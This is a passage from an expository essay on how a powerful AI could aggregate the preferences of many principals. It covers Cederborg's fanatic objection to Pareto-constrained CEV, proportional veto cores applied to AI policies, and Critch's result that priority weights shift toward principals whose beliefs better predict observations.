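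A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* objected that the example needs unbounded utilities, which don't describe people well. If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, the two punishments may be almost equally bad, in which case a tiny chance of the worse one is no reason to accept the lesser one. This is a good answer to a lone fanatic, but not to a larger group. In Yudkowsky's setup, a group with share e of the votes can take everything if the harm it wants is more than (1 − e)/e times as bad as heaven is good. That multiple is about eight billion for one person among eight billion, but only 99 for 1% of the population and 4 for one sadist in a group of five. If harm can be at most 1,000 times as bad as heaven is good, the lone fanatic gets almost nothing, but the 1% still get everything. Cederborg replied with variants that don't depend on comparing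 two extreme punishments, including one in which half the heretics are willing to convert as part of a settlement.

Davidad's constraint takes hell off the menu, so wanting it no longer gives anyone an advantage.

### Two people are enough

Cederborg's argument against the constrained version requires only two people: Gregg, who believes that heretics deserve punishment, and Dave, whom Gregg considers a heretic.

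1. The rule counts every preference of every person, and the baseline is a world without a powerful AI.
2. Gregg believes that anything as powerful as this AI has a duty to punish Dave, and that an AI that neglects this duty is unethical.
3. Gregg would rather have no powerful AI than have an unethical one determine the fate of the world, whatever else it offers him.
4. Dave would rather have no powerful AI than have one punish him.
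5. Every policy either punishes Dave or doesn't.

A policy that punishes Dave leaves him below his baseline, and a policy that spares him leaves Gregg below his. So no policy keeps everyone at or above their baseline, even if the other eight billion people would gain enormously.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Cederborg defends it by arguing that Gregg's outlook combines quite ordinary attitudes. Many people would think badly of a witness to a serious crime who could safely have called the police and didn't. Many also judge others for getting along with someone bad, and care a great deal about who is in charge, apart from what they themselves gain. Some say that heretics should burn in hell, and presumably at least a few mean it. The combination may be very rare, but the rule has to satisfy everyone.

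Gregg will always object, even if his aversion is finite, if living under an unethical AI is worth −60 to him and nothing the AI could give him is worth more than 50.

The fifth premise has a gap if the rule applies ex ante, because the AI could punish Dave with some small probability. Suppose Dave's baseline is 0, an AI that leaves him alone is worth 10 to him, and one that punishes him is worth −1,000. With a 0.5% chance of punishment, he still expects about 5, which is above his baseline. The policy also meets Gregg's baseline if he likes the punishing AI at least 199 times as much as he dislikes the other. However, Gregg may well think that an AI that leaves justice to chance has also failed in its duty. And a rule that secures agreement by giving Dave a one-in-200 chance of torture does little to protect him.

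### Buying off the fanatic

A commenter on Cederborg's 2025 post offered a counterexample with nine heretics and one fanatic, each with one cake. One button can produce twenty more cakes, and another produces torture. The heretics like cake and dislike torture. The fanatic also likes cake, but he likes the heretics being tortured and dislikes each cake they receive as much as he likes receiving one himself. If the AI gives the fanatic eleven of the new cakes and each heretic one, the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off and nobody is tortured.

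The example shows that hostile preferences don't automatically rule out every action the AI could take. The same is true at any fixed rate of exchange between the fanatic's cakes and the heretics'. If he minded each heretic's cake three times as much as he enjoyed each of his own, the heretics could still have five of the twenty.

But peace on these terms limits the heretics, who are nine-tenths of the population, to at most half the cake. An equal split of two cakes each fails, since it leaves the fanatic at 2 − 18 = −16. The heretics' maximum share also shrinks as the number of fanatics grows, because every fanatic needs separate compensation for each cake a heretic gets. With nine fanatics, the heretics could share at most two cakes.

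Cederborg answers that Gregg is not this kind of fanatic. Gregg objects to who is in charge, not to how much anyone gets, so no amount of resources would persuade him to drop his objection. If one person demands something and another refuses it, having more resources to divide doesn't help.

So the dispute is about whether enough compensation would get any person to drop an objection. In survey figures the commenter later cited, over 20% of people agreed that they would take a punch to make sure that someone they dislike received two, and over 16% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. The first group would accept harm to themselves only in exchange for twice as much harm to someone else, so enough cake could outweigh their spite. The second group is closer to Gregg. People can agree with a survey statement without giving anything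 up, though, and most of these people would probably accept a real offer, but the rule fails if even one of them refuses.

### Reflection, weaker AIs and another baseline

The same commenter doubted that Gregg's values would survive the reflection that coherent extrapolated volition requires. Heretics already go unpunished without AI, so it seems odd to object to an AI that leaves them unpunished. Gregg also tolerates ordinary trade that benefits heretics, and the idea of heresy may not mean much to people who know the true nature of the universe.

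Cederborg replied that both worlds contain unpunished heretics but only one contains an unethical AI in charge. New facts might change some people's minds, but they would have to change the mind of every person like Gregg. Cederborg also expects this kind of value to be stable because it doesn't rest on reasoning that could turn out to be mistaken. Gregg classes the AI as unethical because of a single failure, much as people go on calling someone a murderer whatever he does afterwards. Nobody can run the procedure to find out who is right, but the constraint requires reflection to change the mind of everyone like Gregg, and that seems demanding.

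Another suggestion was that the delegates could avoid the objection by creating an AI that is unable to punish Dave and so has no duty to. Or they could create many AIs of roughly human ability, none of which determines the fate of the world. Cederborg answered that creating a successor that can't punish is morally the same as not punishing, and that a powerful AI that fills the world with weaker ones has determined the world's fate.

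This answer works only if a powerful AI exists to make the choice. If people build only limited systems, Gregg has much less to complain about. He may think a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics, but he presumably doesn't think Alice and Bob's household robot has one.

The commenter also hoped that a parliament of minds that had reflected for an eternity would find an ingenious way out. Cederborg pointed out that the constraint is applied before the parliament meets and determines which options the delegates may discuss. They would therefore receive an empty list, and nobody at that stage has the job of extending it. If delegates could add options through clever reinterpretation, the fanatics' delegates could do the same and bring punishment back.

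The commenter estimated a 20% chance that no Pareto improvements exist, but warned that the number was neither stable nor precise. The commenter later understood that the baseline was a world with no superintelligence, and agreed that Gregg's objection succeeds in that case. Gregg objects to the AI's existence, so even an AI that bakes a single cake and then stops leaves him worse off.

The commenter therefore proposed a new baseline, in which the AI exists but does nothing. Gregg can't object to the AI's existence, since it exists in the baseline too. Doing nothing always passes because it is the baseline. Cederborg then introduced a second objector, who shares Gregg's morality but thinks an AI that never acts isn't in charge of anything. This person accepts the baseline but objects to any action short of punishment. The AI is then only permitted to do nothing, which is not a Pareto improvement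 because nobody gains.

The commenter found this second objector less convincing than the first, and each new baseline does require a more particular kind of fanatic. In Cederborg's most extreme case, the baseline is an AI that makes everyone feel as if they were on fire. Even then, two fanatics could block all improvement if each wanted heretics to suffer and everyone alive counted as a heretic to at least one of them.

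If no policy passes, an instruction to choose the best passing policy gives no result, so the designers also have to specify a fallback. In a large population, the system may always rely on that fallback.

### How many principals

The argument depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose one person in a million would veto anything a powerful AI did. A random group of 100 people has a 99.99% chance of containing no such person. That chance falls to one half at about 700,000 people, and a population of eight billion would contain about 8,000 of them. Humanity would have an even chance of containing none only if such people were as rare as about one in 11.5 billion.

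Principals are rarely a random sample, and a hundred members of one sect might all agree with Gregg. But members of a small group can usually find out about each other's values before they commit, and Alice can decline to buy a robot with Gregg. People can't opt out in this way when the principals are everyone on Earth. Treating some 200 governments as the principals would reduce the number of vetoes, though a government with Gregg's views might represent citizens who don't share them.

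Fanatics who would compromise in exchange for enough resources are less of an obstacle, even in large numbers. By the same arithmetic as in the cake example, 8,000 of them would leave everyone else with one part in 8,001 of whatever the AI had to share, which the commenter noted might include septillions of stars. One part in 8,001 of a single septillion is more than ten billion stars for each person on Earth. This division would be a Pareto improvement, though an absurdly unfair one.

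The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Cederborg's. At least one policy will usually satisfy the constraint when the principals are a household, a company or a small group of states. But if the principals are all of humanity and every preference counts, it seems more likely than not that at least one person will have an objection that no compensation could overcome.

### Which preferences count

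The obvious repair is to stop counting some preferences. Harsanyi, whose theorem underlies the weighted sum, wanted to leave some out of the sum too. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argued that sadism, envy, resentment and malice should be excluded from social utility, because utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people and so can't require anyone to help satisfy ill will. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a broader category. He separated *personal* preferences, about what one gets oneself, from *external* preferences, about what other people get. He thought counting external preferences was a kind of double counting, because a person's prospects then depend partly on how much others like or despise them.

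In the cake example, either rule removes the fanatic's hostile preferences. He then cares only about his own cake, so giving everyone two cakes becomes a Pareto improvement.

Both rules have drawbacks. Harsanyi's rule requires somebody to decide which preferences are malicious, and Gregg would say that he is motivated by justice. Dworkin's rule avoids that judgment but excludes kind preferences as well as cruel ones, so a mother's wish for her son to do well adds no weight to what he wants for himself.

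Even if nobody is hostile, there may be no policy that everyone accepts. Cederborg imagines two admirers of ancient Egypt, Intef and Ahmose. Someone long ago built a temple from the stones of an older one, and both temples are now gone. Intef believes that anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. Neither wishes anybody harm, and the AI could easily satisfy either of them alone, but not both. If each would rather have no AI than one that rebuilds the wrong temple, no policy is acceptable to both.

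Cederborg then removes every preference about people or about the AI itself. He also supposes that if this AI does nothing, a later one will destroy the stones and kill everyone. The two men still block everything, because they would regard that destruction as an accident and prefer it to a deliberate wrong. The example depends on two strange people, but it shows that a designer can't list in advance every kind of preference that might cause trouble. The only safe approach would be to list a few preferences to include, such as those about one's own life, and that would leave out everything people care about beyond themselves, such as forests and the graves of their ancestors.

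Leaving out the fanatics themselves is simpler. A commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* asked why not do this, given that the fanatics' preferences are objectively bad, but then gave a practical objection that people will find it harder to agree on an AI that excludes some of them. A Pareto rule also guarantees nothing to anyone it doesn't count. If it counted only the fanatic in the cake example, torturing the nine heretics would be a Pareto improvement.

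Cederborg adds that even if people were removed from the group until some Pareto improvement existed, those left would still include some who are almost as unyielding as Gregg but could just barely be persuaded by offering them something in return. They would have the strongest bargaining position, and they would ask for control over how other people live.

Cederborg suggests giving each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. In the version from his 2023 post, the AI takes a preference about someone, say Dave, into account only if it expresses concern for Dave's well-being or if Dave would approve of the AI doing so. The fanatics in the parliament then have nothing to threaten Dave with. The rule gives everyone the same protection without excluding anyone.

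In Cederborg's example, Dave likes to crack his knuckles and everybody else wants the AI to turn him into someone who doesn't. Dave and the others agree about everything else, feel equally strongly about this, and have no views on personal autonomy. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, while one that gives him a say over preferences about himself, as Cederborg suggests, will leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that no AI can both carry out a group's will and protect its members in this way, and he thinks designers should choose protection.

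The rule's boundaries are hard to draw. An inquisitor who sincerely believes that fire will save Dave's soul is concerned for Dave's well-being, so his preference might pass. Cederborg relies on a common-sense reading of the terms, which would probably exclude the inquisitor but leaves many cases open. The rule also doesn't help with Intef and Ahmose, whose preferences are about stones. This is consistent with Cederborg's claim that the rule is necessary but not sufficient for safety. However, it means that his proposal alone doesn't guarantee that any policy passes.

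Control over one's own affairs can also conflict with Pareto optimality, as Amartya Sen showed in 1970. In his example, two men, one of them a prude, share one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about his own reading, the prude leaves the book alone and the other man reads it, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. An AI that respects each man's control over his own reading therefore reaches an outcome that is not Pareto optimal, unless it ignores what each wants the other to read when it compares outcomes.

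### Holdouts

Gregg vetoes policies because they would make him worse off. An older problem with unanimity rules is that some people who would gain from a proposal veto it anyway to be paid for their consent.

Suppose a developer needs ten plots of land. Each is worth 1 to its owner, and all ten together are worth 20 to the developer, so a sale could create a gain of 10 for the developer and the owners to share. An owner who waits until the other nine have sold for 1 each can ask for as much as 11. If all ten owners see this and each ask for 2.5, the total price is 25, the developer gives up, and everyone loses a deal that could have benefited them all.

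Unanimity becomes harder to reach as the number of principals grows. If each person independently has a 99% chance of accepting a fair proposal, the chance that all accept is 37% for a group of 100 and about 0.004% for a group of 1,000. Outsiders can also exploit a unanimity rule. In the Polish-Lithuanian parliament, a single deputy's objection could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign powers found it cheap to bribe a deputy, and the constitution of 1791 abolished the veto.

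A Pareto constraint has an advantage over a vote here because the AI checks whether each owner gains and doesn't need their signatures. If the AI knows everyone's true preferences, holdouts can't block anything by refusing to sign, although the constraint still doesn't solve the problem Gregg poses. If the AI has to rely on what people tell it, a holdout can claim to have preferences like Gregg's.

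The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who argued in 1896 that parliaments should approve taxes unanimously, settled for approximate unanimity in practice. If 90% approval were enough, a single fanatic or holdout could not block a policy, but an approved policy could harm up to a tenth of the principals, however severely. A more careful compromise would let groups veto some options, and let larger groups veto more.

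## Vetoes in proportion to numbers

The economist Hervé Moulin worked out a compromise of this kind in 1981. Suppose n principals have to choose one of m options. A group of t principals may then veto

v(t) = ⌈mt/n⌉ − 1

options, where the half-brackets mean "round up to a whole number". With 10 principals and 20 options, this gives:

| Size of group | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
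| Options it may veto | 1 | 3 | 9 | 17 | 19 |

Under a unanimity rule, one person could veto all 20.

A group *blocks* an option if there is a set B of options that every member prefers to it, and the group has enough vetoes to strike out everything outside B. The options that no group blocks form the *proportional veto core*. Because the members have to agree on B, five people who dislike different things can't use the nine vetoes they have as a group, only the one that each has alone.

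*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and the other forty rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. A majority vote picks *a*. Under the proportional veto, a group's number of vetoes is the number of options times its share of the voters, rounded up, minus one. For the forty, 3 × 40/100 is 1.2, which rounds up to 2, so they have one veto and use it on *a*. The sixty also have one veto and use it on *c*, which leaves *b*. Ianovski and Kondratev see a good case for *a* if the group is electing a president, but if the options are settlements of an armed dispute, they think *a* is unlikely to stop the violence.

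Alice and Bob have four options (P, Q, R and no robot), so each has one veto. Alice vetoes "no robot" and Bob vetoes P. That leaves Q and R, which are also the two policies that are Pareto improvements. The veto core needs no baseline to reach this result, because "no robot" is just another option. It also doesn't compare utilities between people, because it uses only their rankings.

### Why something always survives

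In Moulin's proof, people take turns striking out options. With 10 principals and 20 options, each option appears on 11 cards, 220 in all. Each person in turn discards 21 cards, each time picking a card with the option they like least among those left. Ten cards remain, and any option on them is in the core.

To see why, suppose a card for option c is left, but a group of t people blocks c. They all prefer every option in B to c, and at most 2t − 1 options lie outside B. Since c was available throughout, nobody in the group discarded an option they preferred to c, so all 21t of their discards came from outside B. Those options had at most 11 × (2t − 1) = 22t − 11 cards between them, which is fewer than 21t for any group of up to ten people, so no such group exists.

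The formula needs the "minus one" because without it, two people with opposite preferences over two options would each strike out the other's favorite, leaving nothing. Moulin also proved that any veto rule that treats groups of equal size alike and always leaves something must leave at least the options in the proportional veto core.

Relaxing the requirement that group members agree on B can leave no options. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) considers a rule under which each member must prefer enough options to the one the group strikes out, but members need not prefer the same ones. Suppose one person ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. The first strikes out c, the second strikes out a, and together they strike out b because the first prefers a and the second prefers c.

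The core often contains many options. Ianovski and Kondratev show that if many people rank a few options at random, the core contains about half the options on average. Designers therefore need a second rule to choose among those options, such as picking the one with the largest weighted sum.

### From lists to AI policies

An AI has too many possible policies to list. A system with six possible actions in each of 243 situations has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even counting only those that never choose actions at random. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) represents the policies as a geometric shape instead.

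For each policy, they record the long-run fraction of time, d(s, a), that the AI spends in state s taking action a. These fractions can't be negative and must add up to 1. The AI must also enter each state as often as it leaves it:

Σₐ d(s, a) = Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s′, a′, s) d(s′, a′)

Here P(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to state s. Since these conditions are linear, the sets of fractions that satisfy them form a shape with flat sides, called the *state-action occupancy polytope*. Each point in it describes a policy, in which the AI takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total fraction of time spent in s. A principal's expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward times the fraction of time d(s, a).

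The shape contains infinitely many points, so counting them is no use, but one can measure volumes. A set's share of the total volume is the chance that a point drawn at random from the shape falls in that set. A group with 30% of the principals may then veto nearly 30% of the volume. Formally, a group S blocks a policy if all its members prefer to it a set of policies with at least

1 − |S|/n + ε

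of the volume, where |S| is the size of the group and ε is a small margin.

Suppose Alice, her sister and Bob share a robot that divides its time between the workshop and the kitchen. The possible policies form a line from "all kitchen" to "all workshop". The sisters want as much workshop time as possible, and Bob wants as little. Bob vetoes the third of the line with the most workshop time, and the sisters veto the two-thirds with the least. This leaves policies with about two-thirds of the time in the workshop, whereas a majority vote would put the robot there all day.

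Ray Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) proved in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core* that some option survives the vetoes. They studied parties that train a shared model without pooling their data, and reported fairer results than existing methods gave on several datasets. Alamdari and colleagues show that the proof extends to policies for any ε between 0 and 1/n. They also give an algorithm that finds a policy in the core in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The number of volume calculations per principal grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

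The algorithm resembles the card game. Each principal in turn cuts a slice with slightly less than 1/n of the original volume from the remaining shape, choosing the part they like least. The AI then follows the remaining policy with the largest total reward. This policy is Pareto-optimal, because any policy that was better for one principal and no worse for the others would also have survived the cuts and had a larger total.

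### What the experiments tested

Alamdari and colleagues did not include the veto core in their experiments, so we don't know how it would compare with the approval, Borda and utilitarian rules they tested. The experiments do show what happens when volumes replace utilities in other rules.

In their simulation, an AI can monitor one of five warehouses at a time. A warehouse that it doesn't monitor may go from normal to risky, and from risky to having an incident. Each principal cares about only some of the warehouses. An incident costs a principal between 100 and 250 units, multiplied by a random factor for that principal, while monitoring costs 1. Alamdari and colleagues compared these rules:

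- The utilitarian rule maximizes the sum of rewards.
- The egalitarian rule maximizes the lowest reward, then the second lowest, and so on.
- The approval rules count a principal as approving a policy if it beats 80% (or 90%) of the volume for that principal, and maximize the number of approvals.
- The Borda rule maximizes the sum of the shares of volume that the policy beats.
- The max-quantile rule maximizes the smallest of those shares.

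They estimated the volumes from 500,000 random policies and averaged the results over ten simulated cases. One scenario had five principals who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten who each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The Gini index measures inequality, with 0 meaning everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the principals' rewards, so higher is better. Both measures use rewards rescaled from 0 to 1 for each principal.

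| Rule | Gini, 5 principals | Nash, 5 principals | Gini, 10 principals | Nash, 10 principals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 80% approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 90% approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

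The utilitarian rule did badly because it gave one principal almost no weight, which was partly a result of the design. The random factors made some principals' losses look larger than others'. The utilitarian rule added the rewards without correcting for these factors, but the measures of fairness removed them. A stronger baseline would have rescaled everyone's rewards before adding them. The results are therefore good evidence against adding rewards on arbitrary scales, but weaker evidence against weighted sums in general.

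The simulation is also small. Alamdari and colleagues think that going beyond thousands of principals, states or actions will require better algorithms.

### Fanatics and victims

Proportional vetoes deal well with Gregg, who accepts no AI that spares Dave. If there are ten principals and 20 policies, 17 of which spare Dave, Gregg can veto only one of those 17.

However, Dave also has only one veto. Suppose the other nine principals all agree with Gregg and rank the three policies that punish Dave highest. Together they have 17 vetoes, exactly enough to strike out every policy that spares him. Dave can strike out only the worst of the remaining three, so the chosen policy still punishes him. A no-one-worse-off rule would have excluded all three.

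No adjustment to the number of vetoes can fix this, because Gregg and Dave are each one person. Any rule that lets one person veto enough to protect Dave in every case also lets Gregg cause deadlock. Individuals also have almost no protection in large populations. If eight billion people choose among 20 options, it takes a group of more than 400 million to veto one. Measuring volume instead of counting options gives each person a veto over one eight-billionth of the policies, which is no better in practice.

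Alamdari and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for individuals: for any number of principals, some policy is at least as good for each of them as 1/e (about 37%) of all policies, measured by volume. The policy at the shape's center of gravity always qualifies, and the max-quantile rule searches for one that does better. This protects Dave much more than a one-in-eight-billion veto, and Gregg can't use it to block every policy. But it guarantees only how the policy ranks for Dave, so if 90% of the possible policies would kill him, one that is at least as good for him as 37% of them may kill him too.

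A designer who wants to protect Dave could forbid some ways of treating people outright and use proportional vetoes for everything else. This seems to me the most sensible way to use such vetoes, but someone still has to decide what to forbid.

### Who writes the menu

The outcome also depends on how the designer counts the options. Suppose the robot's maker adds two slightly quieter versions of P to the list. One is worth 12 to Alice and 2 to Bob, and the other is worth 11 and 3. With six options, Alice and Bob each have two vetoes. Bob vetoes P and the first variant, and Alice vetoes "no robot" and R. The core now contains Q and the second variant. The second variant is worth 3 to Bob, less than the 4 he would have without a robot, and its equal-weight sum is 14, against 13 for Q.

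Volume has the same weakness. If Alice and Bob share a robot that divides its time between workshop and kitchen, the core gives each task about half the time. Suppose the designer splits workshop work into sawing, drilling and sanding in the description. Neither Alice nor Bob cares which of these the robot does, but the shape has more dimensions, and policies that give the kitchen less than 21% of the time now fill half its volume. The core moves to about 21% kitchen time, so Bob loses more than half his kitchen time because the description changed.

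Sometimes it helps to count similar options separately. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that drafts statements for a group, writing a neutral summary 99% of the time and insulting a minority 1% of the time. If each statement's weight is the probability that the model writes it, even a small minority can block the insults. A voting rule that ignores duplicates would instead treat this as a choice between one neutral statement and one insult, and a slight majority could choose the insult. Chooi and colleagues conclude that the weights have to be broadly acceptable to the voters. This moves part of the disagreement to the earlier choice of model or weights.

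Weights can also come from the voters' rankings. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) describes a family of rules that weight each option by the number of voters who rank it among their top k. If k is 1, only P and R have weight in Alice and Bob's case, and adding variants of P changes nothing. But Bob can no longer block P, because R, the only weighted option he prefers to P, has just half the total weight. A higher k protects minorities better, but setting k to the number of options gives the proportional veto core again, which is sensitive to variants.

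### Tests with language models

Chooi and colleagues ran the direct comparison that *Policy Aggregation* lacks, though for written statements instead of policies. They had GPT-5-mini play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each person on a political topic, and rank all 100 statements from each person's point of view. They gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements. They scored the chosen statement by the smallest amount they would have to subtract from every group's share of the vetoes so that no group in the full population blocked it. A score of zero is best.

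| Rule | Average score on abortion |
|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 |
| Borda | 0.0075 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 |

In veto by consumption, all voters use up their least favorite remaining options at the same speed, so the order of voters doesn't matter. The Habermas machine, an AI system that drafts statements of common ground for groups, uses the Schulze rule, which compares options in pairs. Plurality, which picks the statement with the most first choices, did worse than a random pick on all six topics.

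Veto by consumption was bound to do well on a score based on the veto core. The more informative results are that a sample of 20 people and 20 statements was enough, and that Borda, a much simpler rule, came fairly close. Chooi and colleagues also prove that the sample size needed depends on the margin of error, not the size of the population.

They also asked a GPT model to write a compromise itself. This worked fairly well for the mixed population but badly when all the voters were conservatives. For conservatives on abortion, the model scored 0.28 when given only the topic and 0.11 when also given descriptions of 20 voters, compared with 0.18 for a random statement and 0.001 for veto by consumption. A compromise written by a model is therefore a poor substitute for asking the people concerned, although the voters in this experiment were themselves simulated.

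*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) builds fairness into how a statement is generated instead of voting on finished drafts. One of its methods chooses a lottery over complete statements that maximizes Nash welfare. Maximizing Nash welfare is known to give groups a related guarantee.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with the veto core, which can select the one option that everybody disapproves of. Suppose ten people consider eleven options. Each person finds a different one of the first ten intolerable and ranks it last. Everyone also disapproves of the eleventh and ranks it second to last. Each person vetoes their last choice, so only the eleventh option survives, although nine out of ten people approve of each of the others.

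Under their remedy, people say which options they approve of as well as how they rank them. Nobody may help block an option they approve of, and a group's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. A group of s people out of n, up to half the population, can then always veto a share s/(n − s) of the options. Ten people out of 100 can veto 11% instead of 10%, and forty can veto 67% instead of 40%. Any option that lacks majority approval is eliminated.

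Dong and colleagues tested this on data that included 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical question and could mark responses as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a simple majority threshold let through a response that a minority should have been able to block. In 52 cases, a version of the veto core that only adds the rule about approved options let through a response without majority support. Neither happened under the new rule, as the theory guarantees.

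But the extra veto power can eliminate every option, as the new rule does in the example with eleven options. Dong and colleagues allow for this because they ask which options a society consents to, and it may consent to none. A chatbot can then decline to answer, but a robot or a state's AI system may have no neutral way to do nothing, so its designers would again have to choose a fallback.

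## How priorities shift when principals hold different beliefs

So far, Alice and Bob have mostly disagreed about what they want. But people who share an AI system will often also disagree about how the world works, and expected utility depends on beliefs as well as tastes. When their beliefs differ, a Pareto-optimal AI has to shift its priorities over time toward the principal whose beliefs better predict what it observes.

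Critch first proved this in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017). Critch and Russell restated the result the same year, and Desai and colleagues later shortened the proof and built a small AI that follows the rule. The mathematics is fairly simple, but the conclusion is surprising because a principal gains more influence over goals by being right about facts.

### A bet over a cake

Alice and Bob's robot is about to divide a cake. It can give one of them the whole cake or give each of them half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each knows what the other believes and still keeps their own belief.

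Sharing gives each of them 20. Suppose the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By her own beliefs, Alice expects

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and Bob expects 27 by his. Both prefer this policy ex ante, so sharing is not Pareto-optimal.

The policy is a bet for the cake. Critch and Russell compare it to two people betting $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither would base any other decision on the answer, but whoever is holding the money needs it to know whom to pay.

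The bet appeals to both only if each is more than two-thirds sure of winning. At exactly two-thirds, a gamble on the whole cake is worth 20 units, the same as getting half for certain. The threshold is above one half because the second half of the cake is worth less to each of them than the first. At 70% confidence the bet is worth 21, so each gains only one unit.

If Bob were only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to him, so he would refuse it. Different odds could still suit them both. If the cake looks green, Bob gets all of it. If it looks red, the robot tosses a coin to decide between giving Alice the whole cake and sharing it. Alice then expects 22.5 and Bob expects 22, so both expect more than they would get by sharing.

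An AI with fixed priorities can't carry out the original bet. Suppose the robot looks at the cake and then maximizes r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's:

| Alice's weight r | What the robot does, whatever the color |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Shares the cake |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake |

Using the color to break ties doesn't help at weights of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, where the robot is indifferent between two options. At 1/3 the options are sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob, so Alice can't expect more than 20. At 2/3 they are sharing it and giving it all to Alice, so Bob has the same limit. Every fixed weight therefore leaves at least one of them with less than the 27 that the bet offers.

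This is consistent with the earlier result that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum, because those weights are fixed and apply to whole policies, before the robot sees the cake. At that point, the bet maximizes the equal-weight sum of Alice's and Bob's expectations, with 54 against 40 for sharing. The priority weights that the robot uses after it has seen the cake have to change.

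### A model with two sets of beliefs

The cake example involves only one observation and one decision. For longer tasks, the three papers use a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a standard model of acting without seeing everything. At each step, the world is in a state the AI can't see directly. The AI receives an observation that depends on the state, such as a camera image, and then chooses an action. The next state depends on the current state and the action, and this repeats for a fixed number of steps.

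Each principal has their own version of this process. Alice's contains:

- the probability of each starting state
- the probability of each observation in each state
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the AI's action
- her utility for every possible sequence of states.

Bob's version must have the same actions, observations and number of steps as Alice's, so that any policy for one also works in the other. Everything else can differ, even the list of possible states. For example, only Alice's list might include a ghost in the workshop. Because utilities apply to whole sequences, a principal can also care about things that can't be expressed as a sum of daily scores, such as whether the kitchen has ever caught fire.

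Only the principals' predictions of the AI's observations affect the weights, so it doesn't matter whether they disagree about the world or about the AI's sensors. In Critch and Russell's version of the cake story they disagree about the cake's color, and in the other two papers they disagree about the tint the robot's sensors will register.

### The proof

The proof begins with the earlier geometric argument for weights, except that each principal now calculates expected utility from their own beliefs. The argument still works because Alice and Bob agree on the odds of any coin that the AI tosses at the start. A policy is therefore Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximizes

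w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, with the same qualification about zero weights as before. E₁ is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E₂ is one under Bob's.

The same sum arises in a single world that begins with a coin toss the AI never sees. With probability w₁, the coin comes up "Alice", the world works as Alice believes, and the AI's score is her utility. With probability w₂, it comes up "Bob", the world works as he believes, and the score is his utility. The AI's expected score is then w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]. So the Pareto-optimal policies for Alice and Bob are the best policies for an AI that has a single goal and doesn't know how the coin landed.

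The last step is Bayes' rule. An AI in this imaginary world should always choose the action with the highest expected score, given what it has seen so far. Its observations are evidence about the coin, because Alice and Bob assigned them different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin came up "Alice" is proportional to

w₁ × P₁(observations so far | actions so far)

and the probability that it came up "Bob" is proportional to the same expression with w₂ and P₂. Here P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities under Alice's and Bob's beliefs. The AI's own actions are not evidence, since both principals know the policy and agree on how likely it is to choose each action.

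At step i, after the history hᵢ, a Pareto-optimal policy therefore chooses the action, or the lottery over actions, α that maximizes

w₁ P₁(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, α] + w₂ P₂(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, α]

where the o's are observations and the a's are actions. The expectations depend on what the AI will do later, so one solves the problem backwards from the last step. This is the *recursion* in the theorem, and it holds in both directions: a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it satisfies the recursion for some starting weights. With more than two principals, each adds one more term of the same form.

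The rule differs from Harsanyi's weighted sum in two ways. The AI judges how well an action serves Alice by Alice's beliefs, and how well it serves Bob by Bob's. It also multiplies each starting weight by the probability that the principal's beliefs gave to what the AI has actually seen. The ratio of Alice's priority weight to Bob's is thus

(w₁ / w₂) × P₁(observations | actions) / P₂(observations | actions)

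The second fraction is a *likelihood ratio*, which statisticians use to compare two hypotheses.

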